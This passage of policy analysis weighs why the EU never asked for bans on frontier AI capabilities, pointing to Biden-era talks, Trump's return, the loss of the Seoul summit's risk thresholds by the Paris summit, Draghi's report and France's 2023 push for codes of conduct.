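The years before the turn help distinguish the four explanations. In 2023 and 2024, under President Joe Biden, American officials were discussing frontier safety with Europe, and the EU didn't ask for a ban on any frontier capability then either. Pressure from Trump can't explain a position the EU held before he returned to office, though it may now make that position harder to change. On bans, the never-asked explanation is the best.

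The plan governments made in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risk had disappeared by the Paris summit, and with it a possible route to binding limits on AI. If they had set the thresholds, they might later have agreed to forbid models that crossed them. Draghi's report and Trump's return both came between the two summits, so either could have contributed. But France, which hosted the Paris summit, had tried to replace binding rules on models with codes of conduct in November 2023, before either event.
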